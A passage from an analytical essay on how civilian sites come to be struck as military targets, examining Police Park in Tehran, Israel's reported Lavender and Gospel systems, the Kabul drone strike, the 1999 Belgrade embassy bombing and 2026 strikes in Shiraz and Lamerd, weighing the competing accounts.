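- The target was a real police or security building in the park or beside it. An older map of the park's buildings would help to test this, as would images showing whether the impacts were clustered on one structure.
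- Security forces were using the park. On the same day as Parsi's post, Iran International's *Attacks hit sports venues and a water park used by security forces* (2026) reported that they had moved into civilian sites in Tehran for their own protection. Iran International is a Persian-language channel based in London and hostile to the Iranian government, and its report doesn't show that anyone had moved into Police Park. Photographs of vehicles or equipment there from early March would count in favour of this explanation.
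- The weapon missed, or what fell was debris from an interception. A single crater on open ground, with a known target a few hundred metres away, would point to a miss. Fragments could show what kind of weapon it was and perhaps whose.
- The bomb landed somewhere else, and "Police Park" was only the nearest landmark that people recognised. The METIS entry for Basij Park shows how easily that can happen. Geolocated footage or before-and-after satellite images would settle it, and this is the cheapest of the five to check.

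Parsi's explanation has some support, because Israel was attacking many police buildings and a careless search for them would produce this error. In the hypothetical city used in the earlier calculation, more than a third of the places with "police" in their names were not police facilities. But that calculation only shows how many false leads a name search produces. For a false lead to result in the park being bombed, the mistake also had to go unnoticed when a person or program chose an aimpoint in a large green space, even though a look at almost any map or aerial photograph would have raised doubts.

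On present evidence, a strike on a real security target in or near the park is at least as likely as Parsi's version. Israel and the United States were bombing such targets in Tehran, and nobody has produced a case in which either of them selected a site by its name. Only Israel's own records could confirm Parsi's version, and they would have to show that the entry came from a name match, that software made the match, and that nobody reviewed it. In the case of the Niloufar police station, Amnesty International had satellite images, videos and witnesses but could say only that the station was the "likely" target. Neither Israel nor the United States has confirmed carrying out that attack.

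### The House of Officers in Vinnytsia

No public investigation has confirmed that a name alone caused a strike, at Police Park or anywhere else. The House of Officers in Vinnytsia, Ukraine, can be compared with Police Park because it had a military name and a civilian use. Soviet garrison towns commonly had a House of Officers, a social club for officers and their families, but by 2022 the one in Vinnytsia was a concert venue. On 14 July 2022 Russian cruise missiles hit it and other buildings in the centre of the city, which is far from the front, and killed more than twenty people, including children. A Ukrainian singer was due to perform at the venue that evening.

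Ukrainian officials called the attack a deliberate strike on civilians. Russia's defence ministry said the building had been hosting a meeting between Ukrainian air force commanders and foreign arms suppliers. The claim was conceivable, since the Ukrainian air force has its headquarters in the city, but the ministry offered no public proof of the meeting.

The two accounts give little reason to think the name caused the strike. If there was a meeting, Russia had a reason to strike that had nothing to do with the building's name. If there was none, the planners may have had a false report or taken the name at face value, or the ministry may have invented the meeting afterwards. Nobody has alleged that software chose the target. The name could still have mattered after the strike, because a claim about a military conference is easier to believe if the building is called the House of Officers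 than if it is called a concert hall.

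## Houses marked through the people linked to them

An ordinary house can end up on a strike list if analysts believe that a fighter lives there, even if it has no military name, no base next door and no entry in an old database. First, a person or program identifies a man as a probable member of an armed group. Analysts link him to a phone, then use the phone's movements or a population register to link him to an address. They then treat the address as a military target because of him, and an attack may follow when he seems to have gone inside.

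Members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets, and a senior Israeli intelligence official told the Associated Press that this can hold wherever they are. But a house where a fighter only sleeps contributes nothing to the fighting, so the case for bombing it depends on whether he is there. If he is, the deaths of his family are collateral damage, which the attacker has to weigh against the value of killing him. If the man is a schoolteacher, or the fighter moved out last year, the house is an ordinary civilian building that has been misclassified.

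### How the errors multiply

Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 suspected fighters and plans to bomb each of them at home. The percentages below are invented.

| Step | Correct at this step | Still correct, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a fighter | 90% | 900 |
| The phone is his | 95% | 855 |
| The address is his current home | 95% | 812 |
| He is inside when the bomb falls | 90% | 731 |

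Each step is wrong at most one time in ten, yet 269 of the 1,000 strikes go wrong. The table assumes that the errors are unrelated. The total would be lower if they tended to fall on the same people and higher if they tended to fall on different people, but with these rates it must lie between 100 and 300.

Better tracking doesn't protect the people at the top of the table. Of the 100 who are not fighters, about 81 would be in the house where the army expected them, at the expected time, and an army that improved its phone and address data would kill more of them.

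### What Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" reportedly did

The most detailed account of such a chain in use comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. They described three systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel.

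Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live. The military has acknowledged the system and said that it produces targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army's AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day during an 11-day war in 2021, whereas the army had sometimes found 50 a year in the past. A former officer said that a person reviews each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it.

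Lavender marks people. Six officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets told +972 Magazine for *‘Lavender’* (2024) that the system takes in surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known militants to find other people with similar characteristics. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that ranks people by their likeness to known militants. If he was describing Lavender, its scores measured how closely people resembled known militants rather than the probability that they were militants.

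A book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of features that such a system could use: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't mention Lavender, which may not have used these features. If it did, the war would have made the last two unreliable, because habits that might have singled out a few thousand people in peacetime would have described much of the population. About 1.7 million people in Gaza had left their homes by late November 2023, and one of the officers said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war.

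### The 10 per cent error rate

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists. The staff judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without checking why each person was on them.

The other 10 per cent of marked people were wrongly marked. But the check on the sample covered only whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, not their phone or address. The result also applied only to the score threshold in use at the time. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that the army attacked "at a lower threshold" on days when it ran out of targets. A lower threshold adds the people who least resemble known militants, so a larger share of them were probably wrongly marked.

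B. said that the list reached 37,000 names at its peak. +972 had earlier reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If both numbers were exact and covered the same groups, at least 7,000 of the names, or 19 per cent, would be wrong even if the list included every member. The numbers don't cover quite the same groups, because Lavender was also meant to identify members of Islamic Jihad, but the comparison shows that a list of that size is unlikely to have a low error rate unless the estimate was too small.

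The definition of a militant was also loose. One source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil-defence workers, who do rescue work. A program trained on their calls will treat a rescue worker's pattern of communication as a sign of militancy and flag other civilians who share it. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some rescue workers as correct results, and the 90 per cent figure would be too high.

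The officers said the people Lavender wrongly flagged included police and civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

In Arabic, matching a man's nickname as well as his name may add little evidence that he is the militant being sought. Many men go by "Abu" ("father of") and the name of their eldest son, who by custom is often named after his grandfather. A man named Ahmad whose father was Muhammad is therefore quite likely to be known as Abu Muhammad. Suppose 50 innocent men in a city share a militant's name and his father's name, and one man in 50 across the whole city uses the militant's nickname. If the nickname were independent of the name, only about one of the 50 would have it. If custom gives it to half of them, 25 innocent men match on both. A date of birth or an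 identity number would distinguish most of them from the militant, but people seldom mention either on the phone.

### Twenty seconds, then the house

The officers said that the only identity check for a suspected junior militant was to confirm that the target was male, since the armed wings have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to hear whether the voice was a man's. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

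The check could catch a phone that had passed from a militant to his wife, but not one that had passed to his son or brother. B. said that such handovers between men caused most of Lavender's mistakes, and that the new owner would "be bombed in his house with his family".

According to the officers, the army's surveillance systems could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" followed thousands of listed people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. The officer then marked the home for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

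The location could be wrong too. A source in the Gospel report said that the army sometimes fired on the basis of "a wide cellular pinpointing", a rough phone location, to avoid the work of getting a more precise one. The Lavender report adds that officers sometimes didn't check in real time whether the target was at home, so the bomb fell when the target was out. On 10 October 2023 an air strike on a block of flats in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan district killed 40 people. According to +972 Magazine, Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. Nobody has shown that any of the three systems selected that building, but the strike fits the last row of the table.

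### The military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects the account of Lavender. In a statement to The Guardian, it denied using AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict who might be one. It said the system the newspaper described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. According to the IDF, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. It said commanders assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target individually, rather than by category, and do not strike if the expected harm is excessive. The IDF also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their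 homes. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and placing fighters in homes, schools and hospitals.

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with a sentence that is missing from the IDF's own page. In it, the military calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and says that others reflect a flawed understanding of its directives and the law. The military separately denied to +972 that a kill list of 37,000 people existed.

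Much of this denial could be true even if the officers were also telling the truth. A directive that requires an independent examination doesn't show how long the examination took, and a database can contain scores. The two sides directly contradict each other on whether any system predicts who is a militant, and the evidence better supports the officers. The Unit 8200 lecture described such a system before the war. In February 2025 the Associated Press quoted an intelligence officer who had used Lavender as saying that it ranked people from 0 to 100, based partly on their family tree and intercepted calls. An article in the NZ Herald also describes a percentage score, and quotes a former senior military official as saying that reports to the leadership didn't show whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI.

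The 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second check have weaker support, because both come from +972's anonymous sources. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't fully judge such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The IDF doesn't appear to have done so since. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and got no reply.

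According to a report republished by Progressive Hub, the army confirmed in 2025 that its Military Intelligence Directorate keeps a separate database of militants, which contains the names of 47,653 people it considers active in the two armed wings. Sources said the database was based on the groups' internal documents. If it is accurate, there were more than enough militants to fill a list of 37,000. That would remove the arithmetical objection to Lavender's list, but it wouldn't show that Lavender had picked the right people.

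Records made after a strike can't show whether the people killed were labelled correctly either. In +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an officer says his battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them all as terrorists, although all but two had been unarmed. An error rate calculated from such records would be close to zero no matter how many of the labels were wrong.

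The military has meanwhile kept building tools for the same kind of data. The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reported that Unit 8200 had trained a language model similar to ChatGPT on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. +972's sources said as early as April 2024 that the army was no longer generating targets in bulk for the bombing of junior militants at home, partly because of American pressure. By then, most homes in Gaza had also been damaged or destroyed and their occupants had moved, which made the address databases much less useful.

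### An exam list and a word for payment

Someone can also look guilty because nobody has properly read a document or phrase in their file. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that an Israeli intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The full Associated Press investigation includes two of his examples.

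In one case, several people's profiles had the same Excel spreadsheet attached, titled with the Arabic word for "finals". It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 secondary-school students from one area of Gaza. The officer said that it was the only incriminating evidence in those files, and that the system had wrongly identified the students as potential militants. If he had not noticed the mistake, the people concerned could have been wrongly flagged.

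The report rests on one unnamed officer. It doesn't explain why the list counted as incriminating or claim that anyone died because of it. One possible cause is that software treats two names in the same document as a link between two people. Such a link means less as the list gets longer, but a list of 1,000 names would still create 499,500 of them. If one candidate were a militant's younger brother, all the others would be linked to the militant through him.

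The officer's other example was an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the person checking it missed the error at first. The officer caught it because he happened to be there. Otherwise, people who had been discussing payments could have ended up on target lists.

The IDF told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated conversation used to identify a target. In the case of the grip, the first person to check missed the mistake, and a second person caught it. Checking the original recording takes an extra step, because a person's profile shows the time of a call and the names and numbers of those on it, but not what they said.

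The same investigation describes a strike on a car that may have been targeted because it had left a suspected house. In November 2023 an Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon hit a car carrying Hoda Hijazi, her mother and her three daughters, aged 10 to 14. Only Hijazi survived. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, that other intelligence could have placed a person there, and that the car had then left it. He was reconstructing what might have happened, and he acknowledged that either the house or the car could have been the wrong one. A second source confirmed only that the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but wouldn't say whether AI had helped to select the target.

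### The supposed safe house in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, including seven children. The suspicion started with a building. People watching drone video made the mistake, and nobody has shown that targeting software played any part.

Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 Afghans. The U.S. Department of Defense said it had intelligence that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, was planning more attacks from a compound about 6 kilometres from the airport. General Frank McKenzie, then head of Central Command, called the compound "our strongest lead", according to a U.S. Central Command transcript. Intelligence reports had also warned of a white Corolla. When one stopped at the compound on the morning of the 29th, US forces tracked it for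 about eight hours, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon Reverses Itself, Calls Deadly Kabul Strike an Error* (2021).

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who had worked since 2006 for Nutrition and Education International (NEI), a Californian aid group that owned the car. The supposed safe house was probably the home of NEI's country director. ThePrint, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, lists the home among Ahmadi's stops that morning, when he also picked up two passengers and a laptop. PBS reports that ISIS-K fired rockets from nearby the next day, so it was not absurd to suspect the neighbourhood. But the military suspected one particular house, and the rockets were evidence only about the area.

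Once the house was a safe house, the rest of Ahmadi's day seemed to confirm that he was a bomber.

| What the military observed | How officials read it | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at the compound | A visit to an ISIS-K safe house | A call at his boss's home |
| Many stops around the city | Instructions from the safe house | Errands for the aid group |
| Jugs going into the car at an "unknown compound" | Explosives | Water, loaded at NEI's office |
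| A large second explosion after the missile hit | Proof of a bomb in the car | A gas tank |

Each of these observations was about as likely if Ahmadi was an aid worker as if he was a bomber, so none was much evidence either way. White Corollas are also very common in Kabul. The many observations from eight hours of video looked sinister mainly because of the first stop. The Trumpet's *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb* notes that officials didn't know who the driver was when the drone fired. They therefore had no innocent account of his day to compare with their own. McKenzie said commanders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in the preceding 36 hours, and that some of it conflicted.

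The military at first called the attack a "righteous strike", and officials cited the second explosion as a sign that the car had carried explosives. On 17 September McKenzie admitted that the strike had killed only civilians. The Air Force inspector general reviewed the strike, attributed it to errors and confirmation bias, and found no criminal negligence. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 partly blacked-out pages from a separate Central Command investigation. The newspaper had to sue to obtain them.

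## Addresses, compound boundaries and nearby bases

Analysts can also label a building military because of where it stands, even if neither its name nor its residents are suspicious. They may estimate its position from a street address alone, draw one line around a base and count everything inside as military, or suspect a clinic because the nearest building on the map is a barracks. Mapping software can do this for thousands of buildings in seconds, but people made the same errors before they had it. In 1999, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after an officer tried to locate the intended target by drawing lines on a map.

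### From a position to a label

Geocoding turns a street address or place name into coordinates. If nobody has surveyed the building itself, software can estimate its position by interpolation. It starts with the positions and house numbers at the two ends of the street, and places the building as if the numbers ran evenly between them.

Suppose a street called Harbour Road is 500 metres long, with odd numbers from 1 to 101 along its north side. An army wants to strike a military office at number 31. That number is 30 per cent of the way from 1 to 101, so the software puts the office 150 metres along the road. But number 1 is a school whose grounds take up the first 200 metres. The other fifty buildings share the remaining 300 metres, at six metres each, so the office is 287 metres along. The estimate is 137 metres off and falls on the school.

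Many other features of real streets can make the estimate wrong, such as numbers that restart at a junction or a large building with its entrance on a side street. An estimated point also looks the same as a surveyed one, so later users cannot tell them apart unless the software stores the method along with the coordinates.

An analyst draws a compound's boundary by tracing the wall or fence shown on a map or photograph. Suppose Harbour Road ends at a naval base 400 metres long and 300 metres wide. The navy gives up one of its 24 buildings, in a corner of the base, and the city turns it into a clinic with its own gate and a new wall around a plot of 60 by 50 metres. An analyst who traces the old outer wall will get 97.5 per cent of the area right but will mark the clinic as part of the base.

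Software can then compare the boundary with the position of every building and give the compound's label to each one inside it. The resulting list has 24 buildings labelled naval, although one of them is not. The comparison uses only geometry, so the clinic and the ammunition store get the same label.

US target records can distinguish a clinic from the rest of a naval installation, because one identifier covers the whole installation and a suffix marks each facility. The clinic is labelled naval only if somebody copies the installation's function into the clinic's record, or treats the clinic as part of a larger facility instead of giving it its own record. In the essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* (2026), a former intelligence officer who served in the Kosovo war suggests that the second error may have happened at Minab, where the school had once been part of a naval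 base. He supposes that a briefing slide showed the school as just one of several buildings in the target facility, but says he is speculating.

A nearest-feature join takes a site's coordinates and a list of known military places, and returns the closest place on the list with its distance. It returns a match even if that place is 20 kilometres away, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off distance. The right cut-off depends on where the measurement starts. If the list stores only the centre of the invented naval base, the cut-off must be at least 250 metres to include the corners. A circle of that radius covers about 196,000 square metres, and 39 per cent of it lies outside the fence. A family home 40 metres beyond the eastern fence would count as being at the base.

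Measuring from the fence would fix that error, but it would still show only that the home is near the base, not whether the navy uses it.

### The embassy in Belgrade

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its repression of Kosovo. Around midnight on 7 May, a US B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on a building in New Belgrade. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, which was the Chinese embassy. The strike killed three Chinese journalists and injured about twenty embassy staff.

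The fullest US explanation is *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the text of Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering's presentation to the Chinese government that June. The bomber's intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought supplies for the Yugoslav military. CIA officers had begun to consider the headquarters as a target in March. The agency didn't normally assemble target files by itself, and the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reports that this was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign.

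The CIA had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates. Its staff consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the procurement office. The 1997 map placed the Chinese embassy across the river in Old Belgrade and showed an unidentified building where the embassy actually stood.

An intelligence officer in Washington then estimated the position from the street numbers of other buildings. The officer marked the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters on the 1997 map. All three had known addresses and were about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to the boulevard and gave the point where each line met it the street number of the building where the line began.

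This method works only if parallel streets use the same numbering, keep odd and even numbers on the same sides, and continue the sequence where a street changes its name. Pickering said several of these assumptions were wrong. The officer's estimate fell on the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real procurement office.

The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), testimony to Congress by the agency's director, George Tenet, calls the techniques "intersection" and "resection". In army navigation, these terms normally mean finding a position by crossing compass bearings to or from known landmarks. Two accurate bearings will cross in the right place, but applying the techniques to street addresses assumes that a city numbers parallel streets alike, which may not be true. Even the interpolation on Harbour Road had a firmer basis, because it used two known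 numbers from the same street.

This was a location error, because the CIA had chosen a real procurement office but given it another building's coordinates. But everyone who later handled the file believed the building at those coordinates was military, just as they would have if it had been misclassified.

### Why several databases did not help

Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the coordinates and found none. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had it at the old site, some four miles away. US diplomats had visited the new building, its address was in the phone book, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the address correctly, but nobody had entered it in the databases that targeting staff used. Tenet explained that the databases were meant to catalogue targets, so embassies got little attention.

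According to Pickering, the target and "no-hit" databases were not independent, and the old address had spread from one to another, so their agreement did not confirm that the address was correct.

The review at US European Command had a similar flaw. Reviewers compared the coordinates in the target file with those a government mapping analyst had entered in a database, and the two matched. Pickering and Tenet called this process circular, because it could show that staff had copied the numbers correctly but not that the procurement office was at those coordinates.

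Tenet and Pickering both said that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. That is probably true, but only because the estimated location happened to be an embassy. Even a perfect no-strike list would not have revealed the error if the estimate had fallen on an ordinary office block. Catching the error regardless of what stood at the site required someone to ask what evidence placed the procurement office there.

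Reviewers at three CIA meetings considered the nomination without discussing how the analyst had located the target, and the file that went to the military contained no warning about the location. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre (1999) testified that senior officers would have questioned the position if the file had described how the analyst found it. At the approval stage, they normally asked about a target's value and the risk to its surroundings, and assumed its position was correct. Satellite images were little help. An oil refinery is recognizable from above, but one office building looks much like another, and reviewers saw no flags or seals on this one.

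One intelligence officer had doubts because he remembered seeing information that the procurement office was a block away from the chosen building. Targeting was not his job, and he had come across the nomination by chance. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found more evidence that he was right. He then left for a training course on 6 and 7 May without passing it on, unaware that the building was on the strike list.

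When he returned to his office on Friday afternoon, he learned the attack was due that night. He couldn't reach the same officer in Naples, and a second officer there told him the aircraft was already on its way. The staff in Europe later said they thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the procurement agency. He never suspected it was an embassy, and his doubts didn't reach anyone senior enough to stop the strike.

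The two official accounts differ on timing. Pickering said the officer had doubts "early on in the process", while Tenet said the officer raised them very late. The officer may have waited to raise his doubts, but neither document contains that explanation.

Defense Secretary William Cohen at first blamed an outdated map, according to USINFO's *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing*, and that explanation is still common. The map contributed, but a newer one might have shown the embassy and still left out the procurement office. Swan (2000) reported in *CIA-Embassy* for Voice of America that the CIA fired one mid-level employee and disciplined six others in April 2000.

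### China's rejection and the claim of a deliberate attack

China didn't accept the explanation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) argues that the United States knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade and could not have been ignorant of the embassy's location. It also argues that it made no sense to find an air target with an army field method, that American databases were updated often and kept targets separate from protected sites, and that it was inconceivable for a whole chain of reviews to have missed the mistake.

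All five arguments are about what is plausible. The first is partly right, since many American officials did know the address, but the United States says their knowledge never reached the people choosing targets. It agreed to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. China still called the explanation hard to believe in April 2000, according to Associated Press' *China Still Unappeased on Embassy Bombing* (2000).

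*Nato bombed Chinese deliberately* (Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy, 1999), published in the London Observer after a joint investigation with the Danish newspaper Politiken, cited anonymous military and intelligence sources who said that NATO had found the Chinese embassy retransmitting Yugoslav army signals and had removed it from the list of prohibited targets. A NATO flight controller in Naples said that a map of sites to avoid had shown the embassy at its correct address.

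If that map exists, an essential part of the US explanation is false, and a copy would do much to settle the matter. The newspaper's other evidence is weaker. It reported that there had never been a procurement office at the address Tenet gave, and that the real one was some 500 metres down the street. If so, the CIA had the wrong address as well as a bad method, but that wouldn't show that it meant to hit an embassy.

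American officials and a Western diplomat told Schmitt (1999, *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies*) that the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence centre and that two of the three dead were intelligence officers. These details made many people suspicious, and they count somewhat in favour of a deliberate attack. But five 2,000-pound bombs would damage much of any embassy, and might hit the sensitive rooms by chance.

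NATO and the British government denied the Observer's report. William Arkin, a former US Army intelligence officer who had studied the bombing sites, also concluded that the newspaper was wrong, according to Salon (2000), although he had strongly criticised the air campaign in a report for Human Rights Watch. The New York Times published its own inquiry in April 2000 and found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate. FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* welcomed the inquiry.

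The evidence better supports an accident. That account includes a dated series of phone calls and a method that anyone can retrace on a map, and it makes the CIA look careless. The main reason for caution is that the US government investigated itself.

### The ambulance station in Shiraz

A strike on Zibashahr Park in Shiraz on 5 March 2026 destroyed a base of Iran's 115 ambulance service. Local officials said that it killed 20 people and injured 30. A military site lies less than 200 metres away, across a highway, so the strike at first appears similar to the Belgrade case. New Lines Magazine found the site on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, where a user had marked a barracks about seven years earlier. The map also places the IRGC's 19th Fajr Division there, and a satellite image from April 2025 showed parked armoured vehicles. Footage from the day after the strike shows the military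 site undamaged.

Wes Bryant, a former US Air Force targeting specialist who later assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon, reviewed the images for the magazine. He judged that a bomb of about 2,000 pounds hit the largest of the three destroyed buildings and that bombs of about 500 pounds hit the other two. He had never seen a precision weapon miss by 200 metres, and in this case three would have had to miss in the same direction and each hit a building.

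His argument makes a weapon fault very unlikely, but it doesn't completely rule out wrong coordinates. A single error in the file could have shifted all three bombs by the same amount. But then the military site should contain three buildings in the same arrangement as the ruins in the park, and nobody has reported finding them.

In June 2026 Iran International published *Inside the strike on a Shiraz lodging complex* (Alavi, 2026), which argues that IRGC personnel had taken shelter in a municipal lodging complex in the park, beside the ambulance station, and that the complex was the likely target. A news agency linked to the student branch of the Basij militia had reported that missiles hit "dormitory and administrative buildings" and that military personnel were among the casualties. At an official memorial ceremony, the authorities released the names and photographs of 16 people, seven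 of whom were members of the IRGC or the Basij. One officer had links to the 19th Fajr Division, the unit shown across the highway on the map.

The channel's hostility to the Iranian government matters less here because this evidence comes from the government's side, which had little reason to invent military casualties in a civilian park. It is less clear what the men were doing there. The student agency said they were attending courses on border protection, while "sheltering" is Alavi's interpretation.

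The lists of the dead also conflict. New Lines Magazine mentions Iranian reports naming 16 victims from the Islamic Azad University community. The 16 people on Alavi's list include ambulance technicians, municipal workers and a shopkeeper, so the two lists are almost certainly different. The official toll is higher than 16.

Alavi's evidence makes the strike on the lodging complex much easier to understand, but not the destruction of the ambulance station. If Bryant is right, a separate bomb hit the station, so the damage is hard to explain as collateral from an attack on the building next door. The attacker may have had separate intelligence about the station, or may have drawn one boundary around the whole complex and given every building inside it the same status. Alavi found no sign of military use of the station, and public maps showed an emergency medical facility there. No country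 has claimed the strike. US Central Command confirmed that it was bombing Shiraz that day, but that isn't enough to identify the attacker.

### The sports hall in Lamerd

On 28 February 2026, hours after the strike on the Minab school, a missile exploded over a sports hall in Lamerd, a town in the same province as Shiraz. Early reports put the death toll at 18, and later investigations found that at least 21 people had died. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said in May that 24 had died, according to The Tribune's *Iran accuses US of war crime after 24 killed* (2026).

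The hall is directly next to an IRGC compound and a small primary school, which was also damaged. Oman Observer's *Missile hit Iranian sports hall and school*, a reprint of an analysis by The New York Times, says it is not known whether the compound was struck. In a text archived by Airwars, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, suggested that the compound may have been the intended target and said that the building there appeared undamaged in a satellite image from 9 March.

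Investigators agree much more about the weapon than about the target. Three analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes and one at McKenzie Intelligence told the BBC that a missile filmed over the town was probably a US Precision Strike Missile (PrSM). The New York Times reached the same conclusion from footage of a second strike, on a residential area about 900 feet (275 metres) from the hall. US Central Command denied responsibility and accused Iran, according to Wikipedia's *2026 Lamerd sports hall attack*. A later analysis, republished by Iran Chamber Society, counted three strikes in the town. One analyst it quotes accepted that one Iranian cruise missile could malfunction, but doubted that several would fail over the same place at the same time.

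The PrSM makes it harder to work out the target from the damage. It is designed to burst just above its target and spray out small tungsten pellets, as Reader Supported News' *New US Missile Hit Iranian Sports Hall and School, Analysis Shows* explains. Pellet holes in a wall may not show in a satellite image, so the apparently undamaged building in the compound is weaker evidence about the target than the untouched military site in Shiraz. The compound is also much closer, and a missile aimed at it could have burst over the hall without going far off course. The missile was new to combat and had finished prototype testing only the year before.

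A small miss is therefore more plausible in Lamerd than in Shiraz, but it would explain only the strikes on the hall and the school. Either a separate target or a second failure would have to explain the strike on the houses 275 metres away. No public investigation has established which building the attacker meant to hit.

### Four explanations for a strike beside a base

A nearby base doesn't show why a strike hit a civilian building. Its proximity is consistent with four explanations: misclassification, location error, collateral damage, and a deliberate attack by planners who knew the building's civilian use but perhaps believed that troops from the base had moved in. People often take the base as proof of whichever explanation they already favour.

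| Explanation | Where the hits cluster | What the target file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | On the civilian building | That building, described as military |
| Location error | On the civilian building | A different building, with this one's coordinates |
| Collateral damage | On the military target, with less damage further out | The right building, with an estimate of harm nearby |
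| Deliberate attack | On the civilian building | The building's true use |

Investigators can often identify collateral damage from good images, because the heaviest destruction should be on the military target. A weapon that missed usually leaves a single impact in an odd place, such as a road or the corner of a yard. But several precise hits on a civilian building look the same whether the planners had the wrong label, the wrong coordinates or a deliberate plan, so the damage to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade could not settle the dispute between the United States and China over whether the strike was intentional.

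Outsiders can still collect partial evidence. An old image that shows the building inside the base's wall would support misclassification as the explanation. If a nearby military building with a similar address or shape was left untouched, that suggests a location error. In Lamerd, investigators could shift all the impact points on a map by the same distance and direction and see whether they land on military buildings. If an aid group had given the attacker a site's coordinates and the attacker hit the site twice, a deliberate attack would be harder to rule out.

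The target file would usually settle the matter, but even an attacker that can check its own files may not know at once. About six weeks after the Yugoslav campaign, Hamre told Congress that the United States had counted 30 cases of unintended damage. In ten of them, the bombs had hit the right target but also killed civilians. In three, people had identified the wrong target, in two, equipment had failed, and one was the embassy. The Pentagon did not yet know whether a person or a machine was at fault in the other 14. Hamre nevertheless said that the system for locating targets appeared to have worked for 99.9 per cent of more than 900 targets. If all 14 unexplained cases were location errors at separate targets, the figure would have been about 98 per cent.

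## Outdated records and the Minab school strike

Before the 1999 bombing in Belgrade, the databases that American staff searched still listed the Chinese embassy at an address it had left three years earlier. The entry behind the Minab strike had apparently been wrong for about ten years. Both entries had once been correct. This makes an old record harder to doubt than a suggestive name or a nearby base, because an analyst who traces the record to its origin may well find that a competent colleague drew the right conclusion from good evidence.

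### How a target record goes out of date

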